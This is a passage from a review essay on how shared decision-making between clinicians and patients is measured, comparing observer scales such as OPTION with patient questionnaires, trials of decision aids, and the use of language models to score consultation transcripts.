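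Another possibility is that patients judge the relationship rather than the decision. In *Communication competences of multiple sclerosis neurologists during advance care planning conversations*, Giordano, De Panfilis and colleagues (2026) recorded 18 conversations in which people with progressive multiple sclerosis discussed their future care with a neurologist. The patients rated the neurologist's general communication at 92.4 out of 100 and end-of-life communication at 90.1. Relatives gave even higher ratings, but the average OPTION-12 score was 48.4.

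The patients' questionnaire was about communication, so this gap of more than 40 points is not a disagreement about shared decision-making. The neurologists responded well to emotion, making room for the patient to say more after 73% of openly expressed concerns and 59% of hints, and patients could reasonably rate that highly. The neurologists rated themselves at only 69.5, but they answered just two questions, one of them about how comfortable they felt talking about dying.

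Patients' scores also partly reflect the patients themselves. In Verwijmeren and Grootens's study, patients who were more confident about making decisions gave higher SDM-Q-9 scores. Their confidence did not go with higher observer scores (−0.07), although it should have if good doctors had made them more confident.

In the remaining explanations, the observers are at fault because they may miss part of the process. In the breast cancer clinic that Williams and colleagues studied, a surgeon introduced the options and a specialist nurse went over them again about a week later, when the patient usually decided. Some patients had already heard by telephone why they would have a choice. The kidney patients often had months before they needed to decide, so sometimes the recording contained no decision in which the nurse could take their preferences into account.

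Conversations outside the recording probably explain some low observer scores. They are a weaker explanation for why the scores don't correlate, because patients in the Hamburg study made their decision during the filmed consultation. Some had received a decision aid beforehand and others only standard information, but the correlation was close to zero in both groups.

Observers can also miss support that nobody puts into words. The Welsh kidney nurses spent an average of 95 minutes with each patient, yet scored only 8.7 out of 20 for assuring patients of help in thinking over the options. Williams and colleagues argue that the nurses showed their support by spending so long on the options. Kasper and colleagues make the related complaint that OPTION-12 gives doctors little credit when the patient takes the lead.

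Tacit understanding can't be the whole explanation either, because patients and observers in Hamburg also disagreed about things anyone could hear, such as whether the clinician had explained the pros and cons. None of these studies separates the explanations well enough to show how much each contributes. But ignorance of the alternatives is the most serious problem for measurement, because it can distort even an honest patient's answers.

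### The same answers from different patients

Suppose the urologist recommends surgery, explains its risks, and never mentions ablation or monitoring. Mr de Vries agrees and then fills in *The 9-item Shared Decision Making Questionnaire (SDM-Q-9)*, by Härter and Scholl (2022). He can honestly choose "completely agree", worth 5 points, for four of the nine statements: the doctor made clear that a decision was needed, the doctor helped him understand the information, they selected a treatment together, and they agreed on how to proceed.

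The other five statements are about options, their advantages and disadvantages, and his own wishes. If he takes them literally and completely disagrees with all five, his score is 20 out of 45, or 44 on the 100-point scale. But he likes the urologist and remembers a careful explanation of the operation, so he may well choose "somewhat agree", worth 3 points each:

(4 × 5 + 5 × 3) / 45 × 100 ≈ 78

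Another patient hears about all three options, weighs them and chooses surgery. She is a stricter marker and picks "strongly agree", worth 4 points, for every statement, so she scores 80. Mr de Vries, who only endorsed a recommendation, scored 78, so the questionnaire barely distinguishes the two. The patients with bipolar disorder gave an average score of 77.5, which could come from a clinic full of either kind of patient.

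The individual items are more revealing than the total score. Patients of the general practice residents gave their highest ratings for understanding the information and reaching an agreement, which can both happen without the patient having a choice. They gave their lowest ratings for the explanation of advantages and disadvantages and for weighing the options thoroughly. The residents' own answers followed the same pattern.

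Low ratings from patients may also be more informative than high ones, which may only reflect a pleasant discussion. Williams and colleagues went back to the few consultations where a patient or clinician had answered "no" or "unsure" and found little discussion of risks and benefits, sometimes because the patient was distressed or had arrived with a firm preference. A patient who reports that nobody discussed the options is therefore probably right.

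### The authority of the patient's experience

Kasper and colleagues point out that there is no gold standard against which to check either observers' or patients' ratings, so a disagreement between them does not show that the patients are mistaken. Verwijmeren and Grootens distinguish between being involved and feeling involved, and suggest that the second deserves study in its own right. Mr de Vries knows more than any rater about whether he felt respected and whether he would have dared to say no, and both are part of what shared decision-making is for.

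How patients experience a decision also has consequences. In the primary care study of 105 visits, patients whose role in the decision differed from the one they had wanted were less trusting and less satisfied, but the quality of the shared decisions made no difference to blood pressure or to whether patients took their medication over the next four weeks. About 70% of the women with incontinence felt they had the role they wanted. If one of them preferred her physician to decide and was happy with how it went, a low OPTION-5 score is a poor reason to tell her that something went wrong.

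But a patient is an authority on how the consultation felt, not on which treatments were medically reasonable. If Mr de Vries learns a year later that a neighbour with a similar tumour is having it monitored, he may want to take back his high rating, although nothing about the consultation has changed. His preference for leaving the decision to the urologist also carries less weight if he did not know there was anything to decide.

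The questionnaires also may not ask about the parts of the experience that patients consider important. Barr and Elwyn examined 13 patient questionnaires in *Measurement challenges in shared decision making* and found that patients had helped develop only four.

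## Trials that try to raise the scores

If clinicians score low mainly because nobody has taught them to share decisions, training and better tools should raise their scores. Researchers have tested one such tool, the decision aid, in more than 200 randomized trials.

### What the interventions change

*Effect of a patient decision aid on shared decision making in patients with thyroid cancer* (Koot, Ottevanger and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly thorough training course. The doctors did half an hour of e-learning and spent three and a half hours in a group with a trainer. About four weeks later, they had an hour of individual feedback on a recording of one of their consultations. They also received a pocket card with example phrases for each of the four steps. The course concentrated on step 3, exploring the patient's preferences and values, which Koot and colleagues consider the hardest.

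Decision aids mainly support the first three steps. Under the minimum international criteria that Bresser lists, an aid must state that there is a decision to make, give balanced information about the options, and help patients work out what they value. Mr de Vries could use a website at home to learn about surveillance and think about his fear of living with cancer before the visit. Or the urologist could use a set of cards to compare the options with him during the visit.

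Some researchers give patients only a list of questions to ask. This mostly helps with step 2, because a patient who asks about other options may hear about some that the doctor would have left out.

Publicity alone seems to do little. Bresser cites research that found shared decision-making was no more common after a Dutch national campaign, launched in 2021, than before it.

### How far the scores rise

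In Bresser's review, consultations after an intervention averaged 38.4 on OPTION-12 and 47.7 on OPTION-5, compared with 25.1 and 31.8 without one. The 13.3-point difference on OPTION-12 is about half a point per item. Even with an intervention, the average is 1.5 out of 4 per item, between a minimal attempt (1) and the minimum level of skill (2).

It isn't clear how many groups of consultations these averages are based on. Bresser's abstract reports 91 groups for OPTION-12 and 65 for OPTION-5. The main text divides the 65 into 23 groups after an intervention and 42 without one. But it describes all 91 OPTION-12 groups as post-intervention and compares them with 50 others, although the baseline average comes from 76 groups. The abstract and the main text report the same averages.

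A bigger problem is that the two sets of consultations mostly come from different clinics, so part of the gap may have existed before anyone intervened. Comparisons within studies are more reliable and show gains of a similar size. Ubbink and colleagues pooled seven studies of general practitioners and found a rise of 11.7 points (confidence interval 7.5 to 16.0), though the results varied widely. One of the seven apparently compared telephone with face-to-face consultations rather than testing a way to promote shared decision-making, but leaving out this study and another weak one made little difference.

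*Effects of patient decision aids used pre-consult or in-consult* (Knudsen et al., 2026) pooled randomized trials. Aids used during the visit raised OPTION-12 scores by 12.1 points (8.1 to 16.2). One breast cancer trial reported a gain of 32 points on OPTION-5. Training may explain some of these gains, since clinicians were trained in 10 of the 15 trials of aids used during the visit. Where the papers gave details, the training lasted from three minutes to three hours.

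Only one of the trials of aids used *before* the visit reported an OPTION score. The score rose by 9.1 points, and that trial too trained the clinicians. In most of the others, researchers only asked whether patients had discussed the decision with a clinician. Of the patients with an aid, 68.6% had, compared with 50.2% of those without one.

*Effectiveness of shared decision making strategies for stroke prevention* (Ozanne, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of aid together in an American trial of 1,117 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. Blood thinners prevent many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding. The researchers randomly chose whether patients would use an online aid before the visit and whether clinicians would use a similar one during it. OPTION-12 scores were 12.1 points higher with both aids than with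 neither, and each aid raised scores on its own.

### Kidney, shoulder and thyroid clinics

Bresser tested an intervention for patients like Mr de Vries and patients whose kidney cancer had spread. Six Dutch hospitals introduced online decision aids and trained their clinicians, who also received feedback on their own recordings. The average OPTION-5 score rose from 47.2 among 111 patients before the change to 60.5 among 95 patients after it. Clinicians' average score for explaining the options stayed at 2.3 out of 4, but their score for bringing patients' preferences into the decision rose from 1.4 to 2.2.

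The scores seem to have improved where they needed to, but the raters knew whether each recording was made before or after the training. Only 16 of the 45 clinicians took part in both phases, and more nurses took part in the second. Patients were also offered an extra consultation, which raised the average from 1.2 to 2.1 per patient. Because each patient's score covered all their recorded consultations, the extra one probably gave clinicians another chance to earn points.

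Patients' SDM-Q-9 scores barely changed, from 80.0 to 82.7, and the difference could be due to chance. But patients reported more uncertainty about which option to choose (28.0 out of 100 instead of 20.5), and the difference was still there three months later. Bresser suggests that they may have become more aware that they had a decision to make. That is plausible, since a man who thinks surgery is his only option has no choice to be uncertain about, but more information may also have worried people.

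The gain was even larger in *Impact of a Decision Aid on Perceptions of Shared Decision-Making*, the study of shoulder pain, where OPTION-12 scores rose from 22 to 47 on a 100-point scale. However, the researchers observed only 18 consultations without the aid and 16 with it, mostly with physiotherapists, and did not assign patients at random. Two of them sat in on the visits and scored them on the spot, knowing whether the clinician was using the aid, which their team had developed.

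Another reason for caution is that this small sample must be unusual in some way. Within each phase, the correlation between observers' and patients' scores was almost 0.9, whereas it averaged about 0.1 in the other studies that compared the two.

A more rigorous study by Koot and colleagues found no gain. They trained all the doctors, then randomly assigned 86 patients with thyroid cancer to receive an online decision aid or the usual information. Raters who did not know which patients had the aid gave average OPTION-5 scores of 52 with it and 54 without it. The spread of the scores suggests that the aid is unlikely to raise them by more than about 4 points.

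Koot and colleagues think the training had already raised the scores so much that the aid could add little. They point to a similar trial in which trained oncologists scored about 50 whether or not their patients also received a communication aid. But nobody recorded the thyroid doctors before their training. Only about half of the hospitals invited agreed to take part, so these doctors may have been good at sharing decisions to begin with. And the kidney clinics went from 47 to 60, so clinicians can score higher than the low fifties.

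### Observers notice more than patients do

*A review of activities to help healthcare professionals share decisions about care* (Légaré, Adekpedjou and colleagues, 2018) covers 87 studies of all kinds of attempts to get clinicians to share decisions. It was published by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. To combine results from different scales, the reviewers divided each difference between groups by the standard deviation of the scores. An effect of 0.7 would be about 10 points on OPTION-5 if scores varied as much as in the thyroid trial.

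| Target of the intervention | Effect on observers' scores | Effect on patients' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.54 (−0.13 to 1.22) | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.48) |
| Clinicians | 0.70 (0.21 to 1.19) | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) |
| Both | 1.10 (0.42 to 1.79) | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.28) |

Training clinicians apparently made a difference that observers could hear, but patients didn't report it. Patients may already have been scoring too close to the top of the scale, as they probably were in the kidney clinics. Only interventions aimed at patients alone clearly affected patients' reports, perhaps because patients who have read about their options can say they know them even if the doctor behaves as before. If that were the reason, interventions aimed at both patients and clinicians should have had a similar effect, but theirs was smaller.

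Légaré and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low or very low and concluded that it is uncertain whether any of the interventions work. Many studies were poorly reported, and in some the comparison group may have received part of the intervention. But their search ended in June 2017. Given the trial by Ozanne and colleagues and the later pooled results, it now seems fairly safe to say that decision aids used during the visit raise observers' scores. The evidence for training alone is still weak.

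### Do choices fit patients' values better?

A higher score matters most if patients end up with treatments that suit them. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. Across 21 of these trials, patients with an aid were 1.75 times as likely as those without one to make an informed choice that matched their values (1.44 to 2.13). The reviewers rated the certainty of this result as moderate.

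The reviewers had high certainty about several other benefits. Patients with an aid scored 12 points higher on a 100-point scale of knowledge and were nearly twice as likely to judge risks accurately. They also felt better informed and clearer about their values, but they did not regret their decisions any less.

The figure of 1.75 could reflect better knowledge alone, because measures of this kind usually require patients to be well informed *and* to choose in line with their values. Suppose 40 of 100 patients are well informed under usual care, and 60% of those choose what suits them, which makes 24 good decisions. If an aid raises the number of informed patients to 70 and changes nothing else, there will be 42 good decisions, 1.75 times as many. Knowing more is worthwhile in itself, but treatment would fit patients' values no better than before.

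In a Danish trial, *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 20 surgeons to use a booklet during consultations about severe hip or knee arthritis or to carry on as usual. The main measure was the share of their 581 patients who were well informed and received the treatment they preferred, which was 43% in the booklet group and 44% in the other. CollaboRATE top scores were also similar, at 35% and 32%. These results are hard to interpret because 58% of patients were well informed in both groups, so the booklet could not have raised the main measure by making patients better informed.

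Yet surgeons who used the booklet scheduled 62% of their patients for surgery, compared with 84% in the other group, and fewer of their patients said they preferred surgery. Hearing about the alternatives may have changed what patients wanted. If so, the same proportion could get their preferred treatment even though many chose differently. But the surgeons helped recruit the patients and knew which group they had been assigned to. Knee patients in the booklet group also rated their health better, so they may have needed surgery less. By six months the gap had narrowed, with 79% of the booklet group and 88% of the other group having had surgery, a difference that chance could explain.

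### Is lack of time the reason?

In most trials, raising clinicians' scores did not make visits much longer, which is evidence against the idea that clinicians share few decisions because they have no time. The 2024 Cochrane review found that visits took 1.5 minutes longer when clinicians used an aid during them, and did not take longer when patients used one beforehand. In *Making sense of diabetes medication decisions*, a conversation aid raised OPTION-12 scores by 7.3 points, while visits averaged 26 minutes with the aid and 28 without it. Ozanne and colleagues found no significant difference in visit length.

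Van Veenendaal, Chernova and colleagues (2023), in *Shared decision-making and the duration of medical consultations*, reviewed 63 studies and also found that the most common result was no difference in visit length. But visits grew longer by an average of 1 minute 30 seconds when the intervention was only for clinicians, and by 2 minutes 5 seconds in primary care. Ubbink and colleagues report that general practitioners' visits averaged 15.6 minutes before an intervention and 17.5 after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

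If every visit took about two minutes longer, a general practitioner who sees 25 patients a day would need another 52 minutes, although not every visit involves a preference-sensitive decision. Some of the time may also move outside the consultation. Patients in the thyroid trial spent an average of 39 minutes with their decision aid, which is not counted in the consultation length.

The extra time needed may also depend on the size of the improvement. A gain of about 12 points seems to take a minute or two, but the kidney clinics, which reached an average of 60, increased their total consultation time from 24 to 35 minutes. Bresser thinks consultation time may fall as clinicians get used to the aid. Clinicians can do noticeably better in nearly the same time, so lack of time can't be the main reason for average scores of 25, though it is a more convincing reason why general practitioners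 don't reach 60.

### Lasting habits or learned phrases

Most trials score visits while the intervention is still new, so they provide little evidence about whether the gains last. Clinicians may improve with practice. In *A Decision Aid to Support Shared Decision Making About Mechanical Ventilation*, a small study of patients with severe lung disease, OPTION scores rose by 1.9 points out of 40 each time a clinician used the aid again. But Bresser reports that fewer than half of newly developed decision aids remain in use after the research ends, which limits clinicians' chance to improve with them.

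Clinicians may also learn what raters listen for. The thyroid doctors carried a card of example phrases for the kinds of behaviour that OPTION-5 rewards. An aid used during the visit can raise the score almost automatically, because a doctor who reads out the options with their pros and cons earns points for listing and explaining them. If the doctor then asks Mr de Vries what matters most to him and books the operation that was already planned, the score will rise even though Mr de Vries had no more influence on the decision than before.

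Koot and colleagues tested whether the trained doctors knew what their patients valued. They asked patients whether they would accept any treatment that prolonged their life, whatever the side effects, and whether they would refuse one that kept them from leading a normal life. The doctors correctly predicted the answers of 39 of 57 patients to the first question (kappa 0.32) and 32 of 57 to the second (kappa 0.03, hardly better than guessing). This is disappointing after a course that focused on patients' values. But about four in five patients in the trial had low-risk cancer and were mostly deciding how much of the thyroid to remove, so their doctors had little reason to discuss such drastic trade-offs.

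There is better evidence that decision aids change who decides. In the 2024 Cochrane review, patients with an aid were 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician, and the reviewers rated this finding as highly certain. The kidney patients also reported a somewhat more active role after the intervention, but that difference could be due to chance.

Treatment choices did not change much in the trials on atrial fibrillation and diabetes, even though the scores rose. Patients may still have taken a real part in the decisions. Most may have wanted the usual treatment anyway, and if ten patients change their minds and start a drug while ten others change their minds and decline it, the totals stay the same. To find out, researchers would have to check whether patients with different values became more likely to choose different treatments.

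Using patients as raters might also help to detect empty phrases. In *Involving patient partners as appraisers of shared decision making* (2026), patients who learned to score consultations paid close attention to the doctor's tone of voice and to whether the patient seemed understood. They might notice if a doctor asked Mr de Vries what mattered to him and then didn't listen to the answer.

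## Whether a low score means the patient did not decide

Clinicians can earn OPTION points with phrases that don't affect the decision. But a patient may also decide carefully in a consultation that raters score close to zero. If that happens often, the low average scores are weak evidence that patients rarely share in decisions.

### Patients who have already decided

Suppose Mr de Vries has spent two weeks reading about small kidney tumours. He tells the urologist that he has compared surgery, ablation and monitoring, and that he wants surgery because he would worry constantly about an untreated tumour. The urologist agrees and books the operation. Mr de Vries has decided, but the consultation would score low on OPTION-12, which rates the clinician, because the urologist did hardly anything on its list. Elwyn and colleagues concede in their manual that somebody should also measure what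 the patient contributes.

Melbourne, Sinclair and colleagues (2010), in *Developing a dyadic OPTION scale to measure perceptions of shared decision making*, responded with Dyadic OPTION, a pair of 12-item questionnaires, one for the patient and one for the clinician. According to the 2018 review of instruments by Gärtner and colleagues, it is based on a definition in which both people recognize that there is more than one reasonable option, compare the options and agree on what to do. Mr de Vries's answers could reflect reading and thinking that no recording captures. But Dyadic OPTION has no outside observer, so it has the usual weakness of questionnaires, that patients may not know what was missing from the consultation. MAPPIN'SDM, another instrument in the same review, collects ratings from the patient, the doctor and an observer.

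A better reply to the objection is that clinicians cannot know whether a patient who has already decided is well informed unless they check. One breast cancer patient in the study by Williams and colleagues had known from the start which operation she wanted. The nurse told her, "I have no wish to change your mind on that", but went through the pros and cons anyway, in case they included something that would change her decision and that she would otherwise learn too late. Williams and colleagues argue that such a consultation should count as shared if the choice fits the patient's goals and the patient understands the pros and cons correctly. A clinician who checks both will earn points on OPTION-5 for information and preferences.

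Patients' own contributions also don't seem large enough to explain the low scores. Braddock and colleagues counted an element no matter who mentioned it, but only about one in five decisions met their most lenient standard.

### Behaviours that are rarely worth the time

Item 3 of OPTION-12 scores whether the doctor asks if the patient prefers leaflets, videos or conversation, a question few patients need. In the conversations about future care that Giordano and colleagues recorded, every neurologist scored 0 on this item, because the conversation followed a booklet and there was nothing to ask. Without it, their average would have been 53 instead of 48. Giordano and colleagues also added an item on exploring the patient's values, which they thought was an important omission from the scale.

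Item 10, on whether the doctor asks how involved the patient wants to be, is harder to dismiss, because a doctor who never asks can only guess. But according to the manual, patients often do not understand the question, so a doctor may have good reason not to start with it.

Dropping both items makes only a modest difference. Together they account for 8 of the 48 points. Even if clinicians earned all their points on the other ten items, Bresser's average of 25.1 for usual care would rise only to

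25.1 × 48 / 40 ≈ 30

OPTION-5 already leaves both items out, and its average is about 32.

### Visits with nothing to decide

A patient who comes in to have stitches removed has no options to weigh. Elwyn and colleagues reply that many, if not most, clinical problems can be managed in more than one way, because doctor and patient can always choose not to intervene. But that choice isn't always reasonable, as with an infected wound. Under the manual, raters must complete the whole scale even when they find no clear decision, so visits like these lower the average score.

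Nobody knows how many there are. Suppose a third of the consultations behind the OPTION-12 average contained no preference-sensitive decision and scored 5 each. The remaining consultations would then average

(25.1 − 5 × 1/3) / (2/3) ≈ 35

This correction would be substantial and probably matters most in general practice, where many visits are routine. But scores can also be low when patients clearly have a choice. The Hamburg consultations about immunotherapy for multiple sclerosis averaged 30, and the conversations about lung cancer screening averaged 6.

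### Decisions that take several visits

When a decision is spread over several visits and people, any one recording can score lower, as happened in the Welsh kidney clinic. Decisions can also depend on one another. One breast cancer patient asked whether she could have reconstruction straight after a mastectomy, and the consultant explained that this might depend on whether she needed radiotherapy. Her choice of operation depended partly on a later decision, and a rater who has to score only one decision will miss some of that connection.

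Even so, the lowest-scoring kidney consultation in the study by Williams and colleagues got 47.5, well above the usual average. These nurses had trained in shared decision-making and had far more time than most, but their scores show that a recording of one stage does not have to score badly.

Differences between settings also count against this explanation. Hospital patients with cancer or kidney disease probably see more people before deciding than patients in general practice do, but OPTION-12 scores are higher in hospitals. And when a doctor orders a test or changes a prescription during a visit, the patient can't share in that decision at a later one.

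### Patients who want the doctor to choose

Researchers usually ask patients whether they would rather make the decision themselves (an active role), share it (collaborative) or leave it to the doctor (passive). The share who prefer a passive role varies widely. It was 60% among 304 patients with high blood pressure in *The role of medication timing and patient involvement in adherence to treatment* and 8% among 71 kidney transplant patients in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*. Among 761 mostly Swiss patients in *Patients’ Preference for Participation in Medical Decision-Making*, 22% preferred a passive role and 62% a collaborative one. *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded* cites two large surveys, in which 24% of older Germans and 8% of American adults imagining a cancer diagnosis preferred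 a passive role.

The same person may want different roles in different decisions. *Preferred problem solving and decision-making role in fertility treatment* asked 246 women who had been through an unsuccessful IVF cycle to imagine two situations. Only 2% wanted to leave a decision about fertility treatment to the doctor, but 41% wanted to leave a decision about chest pain to the doctor. A doctor therefore can't safely infer a patient's preferred role from the kind of person they are or from what they wanted last time.

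*Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that on average 60% of patients had the role they wanted. The others had generally wanted more say. Patients preferred a passive role more often when researchers asked them after the decision, perhaps because people come to accept the role they were given. *A meta-analysis on the role older adults with cancer favour*, which covers 17,197 adults with cancer, found a shift towards preferring more active roles over the last decade.

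A patient's preference for a passive role is also a weak excuse for a low score, because a urologist who involves Mr de Vries and then decides at his request can still get full marks. Many patients seem to want something like this. In several studies reviewed in *Shared decision making in surgery*, patients wanted detailed information and a part in the discussion but wanted the surgeon to decide. Some breast cancer patients wanted guidance because they did not trust their own judgement, but they felt that the decision was partly theirs because they could discuss a recommendation and refuse it.

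### When comparing options is the wrong method

A more radical objection is that OPTION measures only one way of sharing a decision. Hargraves, Montori and colleagues argue in *Purposeful SDM* that the main purpose of shared decision-making is to respond well to the patient's problem, and that involving the patient is not necessarily an end in itself. Montori, Ruissen and colleagues (2022) turn this into a practical method in *Shared decision-making as a method of care*. Clinician and patient first work out what the problem is, then choose a way of working on it, and switch if that way turns out to be wrong.

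Ruissen, Montori and colleagues (2023), in *Problem-based shared decision-making in diabetes care*, illustrate the four ways with an invented patient, Emma:

- At 52, her blood sugar is rising. She and her clinician compare the available drugs and choose insulin (*weighing alternatives*).
- Some years later, insulin is causing dangerous drops in her blood sugar. Her family wants her to cut back, but she fears the complications of diabetes. They settle on a less intensive treatment without insulin (*negotiating conflicting desires*).
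- Her spouse develops cancer, and caring for him leaves her little time for her diet and exercise. She and the clinician work out a plan to try and adjust over the next few months (*solving a problem*).
- At 81, after three years of dialysis, she realizes in tears how much it is taking from her life. They begin to consider stopping (*developing existential insight*).

When Emma was caring for her spouse, a list of drugs with their pros and cons would have helped little, because nobody knew what the options were until she described her days. Montori and colleagues warn that the wrong method can do harm, for example when a clinician asks distressed relatives to choose life-support treatments from a list.

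Even when there are options to compare, a clinician can start with the issues that matter to the patient. The conversation aid in the diabetes trial is organized by such issues, including weight, daily routine and cost. *Leading with options or issues to support purposeful shared decision-making* (Loor-Torres, Bui and colleagues, 2025) discusses this choice.

If OPTION recognizes only the first way of sharing a decision, visits that used the others should score lower. Ruissen and colleagues checked this in the 100 diabetes visits, 86 of which contained at least one of the four forms:

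| What the coders found in the visit | Visits | Average OPTION-12 score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing alternatives, alone or with other forms | 52 | 26.4 |
| Only other forms | 33 | 20.5 |
| None of the four forms | 14 | 17.3 |

Visits with only the other forms scored 3 points higher than visits with none, a difference that chance could easily explain. OPTION-12 is therefore poor at detecting when a doctor and patient solve a problem together, which supports the objection.

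But the visits that did involve weighing alternatives still averaged only 26, compared with about 23 for all the visits in the table. Restricting the scale to the conversations it suits best would add about 3 points, so most of the low score must have another cause.

It is also unclear how much the figure of 86 visits proves. Ruissen and colleagues counted instances of each form without judging how well the clinicians used them. Two people coded every visit and settled disagreements by discussion, but nobody outside the team has validated the coding scheme, and one of the coders had helped propose the four forms. A brief exchange about fitting tablets around breakfast might count as solving a problem together, even if the doctor had already chosen the tablets. It is reasonable to count that exchange as working together, but it doesn't show that the patient had a say in choosing the treatment.

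### Informing people and persuading them

Recruitment to clinical trials is a useful test case because the clinician has to inform the patient and usually also hopes the patient will agree to join. In *Shared decision-making and behaviour change collide*, Stephen, Matuluko and colleagues (2025) analysed 53 recorded consultations about joining one of three trials, on gallstones, lymphoma and a type of brain tumour. They scored shared decision-making with OPTION-5 and also looked for techniques from a standard list of 93 ways to change behaviour.

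The clinicians informed patients fairly thoroughly. In all 53 consultations they described the treatments or alternatives, and in 49 the discussion was balanced. But they explored the patient's preferences in only 17, and the average score for building preferences into the decision was close to 0 out of 4. The average total score was 27.7 out of 100.

Telling a patient how a trial treatment may affect their health can both inform and persuade them. It is one of the 93 techniques, and Stephen and colleagues found it in every consultation. Asking about preferences is different, because the answer may be a reason to say no. For example, a man with gallstones who dreads surgery has a good reason not to join a trial that might assign him to it. A recruiter who never asks about his preferences may never hear that reason, even after giving him an accurate and balanced explanation.

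Sixteen of the 53 patients declined to take part. Their consultations had an average OPTION score of 25, compared with 29 for those who agreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some may have declined because it was easier to change nothing, but they did not go along with the recruiter's proposal. So patients can evidently make up their own minds in consultations with low scores. The 37 who agreed are more worrying, because we can't tell from their consent or the OPTION score which of them would have declined if someone had asked what they wanted.

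### Testing the decision itself

Another approach is to assess the decision instead of the conversation. Measures of this kind usually combine a test of the patient's knowledge with a check on whether the treatment fits what the patient values. *Measuring Decision Quality* (Sepucha and Fowler, 2013) suggests that they could show how well providers support patients' decisions.

The trials in *Peering into the black box*, a meta-analysis of how clinicians use decision aids during visits, tested knowledge with true-or-false questions about the problem, the alternatives, and their main benefits and risks. Researchers sometimes also asked patients to estimate their own risk and compared the answer with the calculated figure. Knowledge is a good test of whether the patient *could* have decided. If Mr de Vries marks "small kidney tumours can be monitored" as false, he did not weigh monitoring. But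 someone who guesses will get about half the questions right, and a patient can know all the facts and still simply do what the doctor recommends.

Fit is harder to measure. For example, two clinics might each treat 100 patients with small kidney tumours, 50 who mainly fear living with cancer and 50 who mainly fear an operation.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who fear cancer and have surgery | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
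| Patients who fear surgery and have surgery | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Treatment fits the patient's main fear | 80% | 50% |

In clinic B, patients' values make no difference to their treatment, as one would expect if everyone endorsed the same recommendation. But the percentage of patients whose treatment fits their values can mislead on its own. If 90 of 100 patients mainly feared cancer, a urologist who operated on everyone without asking would achieve a fit of 90%. Checking whether patients with different values get different treatments is therefore more informative. This check requires many patients, so it can show whether a clinic responds to values but not whether a particular man decided. Researchers also need to record values before the doctor makes a recommendation, since patients may adjust what they say they value to fit the advice.

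Measuring regret instead can make a good conversation look bad. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* reports that regret is more common among patients who felt torn during the consultation, and a patient may feel torn because they learned about a good alternative.

There is little evidence that higher OPTION scores predict better decisions. Decision aids raise both OPTION scores and patients' knowledge, but patients can learn from an aid whatever the doctor does, so this does not show that a better conversation improves the decision. The thyroid doctors averaged just over 50 on OPTION-5 but were poor at predicting what their patients valued. Montori and colleagues caution against judging the process by patients' medical outcomes, because many other things affect those, including chance. Until researchers compare OPTION scores, knowledge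 and how well decisions fit what patients value, all for the same patients, a high score is best read as a sign that the patient had a good opportunity to decide.

### How far the objections change the estimate

Accepting two of the objections raises the estimate of how much clinicians share decisions. If we drop the two rarely useful items and assume that a third of consultations had nothing to decide, the average OPTION-12 score for usual care rises from 25 to about 43. Even with these generous assumptions, the average is only 1.7 points out of 4 per item, which is below the minimum level of skill.

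Patients who prefer the doctor to choose barely change the estimate, because a clinician can involve them and still score well. Decisions spread over several visits explain some low scores in hospitals, but probably few in general practice, where scores are lowest. Patients who arrive informed must account for some low scores too, though nobody has counted how many. The problem-based account changes the estimate most, but mainly because it counts other kinds of cooperation. It gives little reason to think patients weigh alternatives more often than the scores suggest.

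A low score for a single consultation is good evidence that the clinician did little to help the patient decide, but much weaker evidence that the patient didn't decide. The evidence that the patient didn't decide is stronger when they had no earlier chance to think about the choice. For example, the man who said okay when his doctor suggested a lung scan had probably not read about overdiagnosis beforehand.

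## Language models as raters of consultations

Scoring a consultation with OPTION takes so much work that hardly anyone does it outside research. In the thyroid cancer trial, Koot and colleagues had two experienced raters score every recording. Pandi Selvaraj, Yen and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to evaluate the offer of options*, paid raters $25 an hour. Visits averaged 24 minutes and took about as long to score, so two raters cost $20 per visit. Scoring 10,000 such visits a year would cost a clinic $200,000.

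A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a transcript for much less. Checking a visit for a single behaviour cost 1.7 cents with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 70 cents with GPT-4, not counting recording and transcription. Some clinics already use software that transcribes visits to write the doctor's notes. If automatic scores were good enough, clinics could score every recorded visit instead of a few from volunteers. The urologist could then learn the same afternoon that nobody had asked Mr de Vries what he was afraid of.

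### Breast surgery visits in 120-line pieces

The most detailed test is by Selvaraj, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the Observer OPTION-5 measure of shared decision making*. They used transcripts of 287 visits in which women with early breast cancer and one of 12 surgeons discussed whether to remove the tumour or the whole breast. Two trained raters had already scored the recordings with OPTION-5. The researchers developed their instructions to the model (the prompt) on 40 transcripts and tested them on the other 247. The scoring worked like this:

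1. Software cuts the transcript into pieces of 120 lines, because models do worse with long texts. The average transcript had 488 lines, or about four pieces.
2. The model reads one piece, picks out passages that bear on any of the five items, and gives each a score from 0 to 4 with a short explanation.
3. For each item, the software averages all the scores above 0. The item gets a 0 only if the model found nothing in any piece.
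4. The software adds up the five items and rescales the sum to 0–100.

Oddly, the averaging in step 3 means that brief later mentions can lower the score for a good explanation. If the urologist explains the three options to Mr de Vries very well, earning a 4, and later returns to them twice in passing, earning a 1 each time, the average is (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2. Without the later mentions, the score would have stayed at 4.

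The wording of the prompt mattered most when the model scored one item at a time. The correlation between its scores and the human ones rose from 0.22 with only the item's definition to 0.45 with a description and sample phrases for each score level. When the model scored all five items at once, the examples made little difference (0.50 with them, 0.46 without). A model that scores only one item often mistakes the other four for it.

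With the best prompt, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's had a correlation of 0.59. For four other models, including smaller versions of these two, the correlations were between 0.20 and 0.40. The correlation between the two human raters' scores was 0.77.

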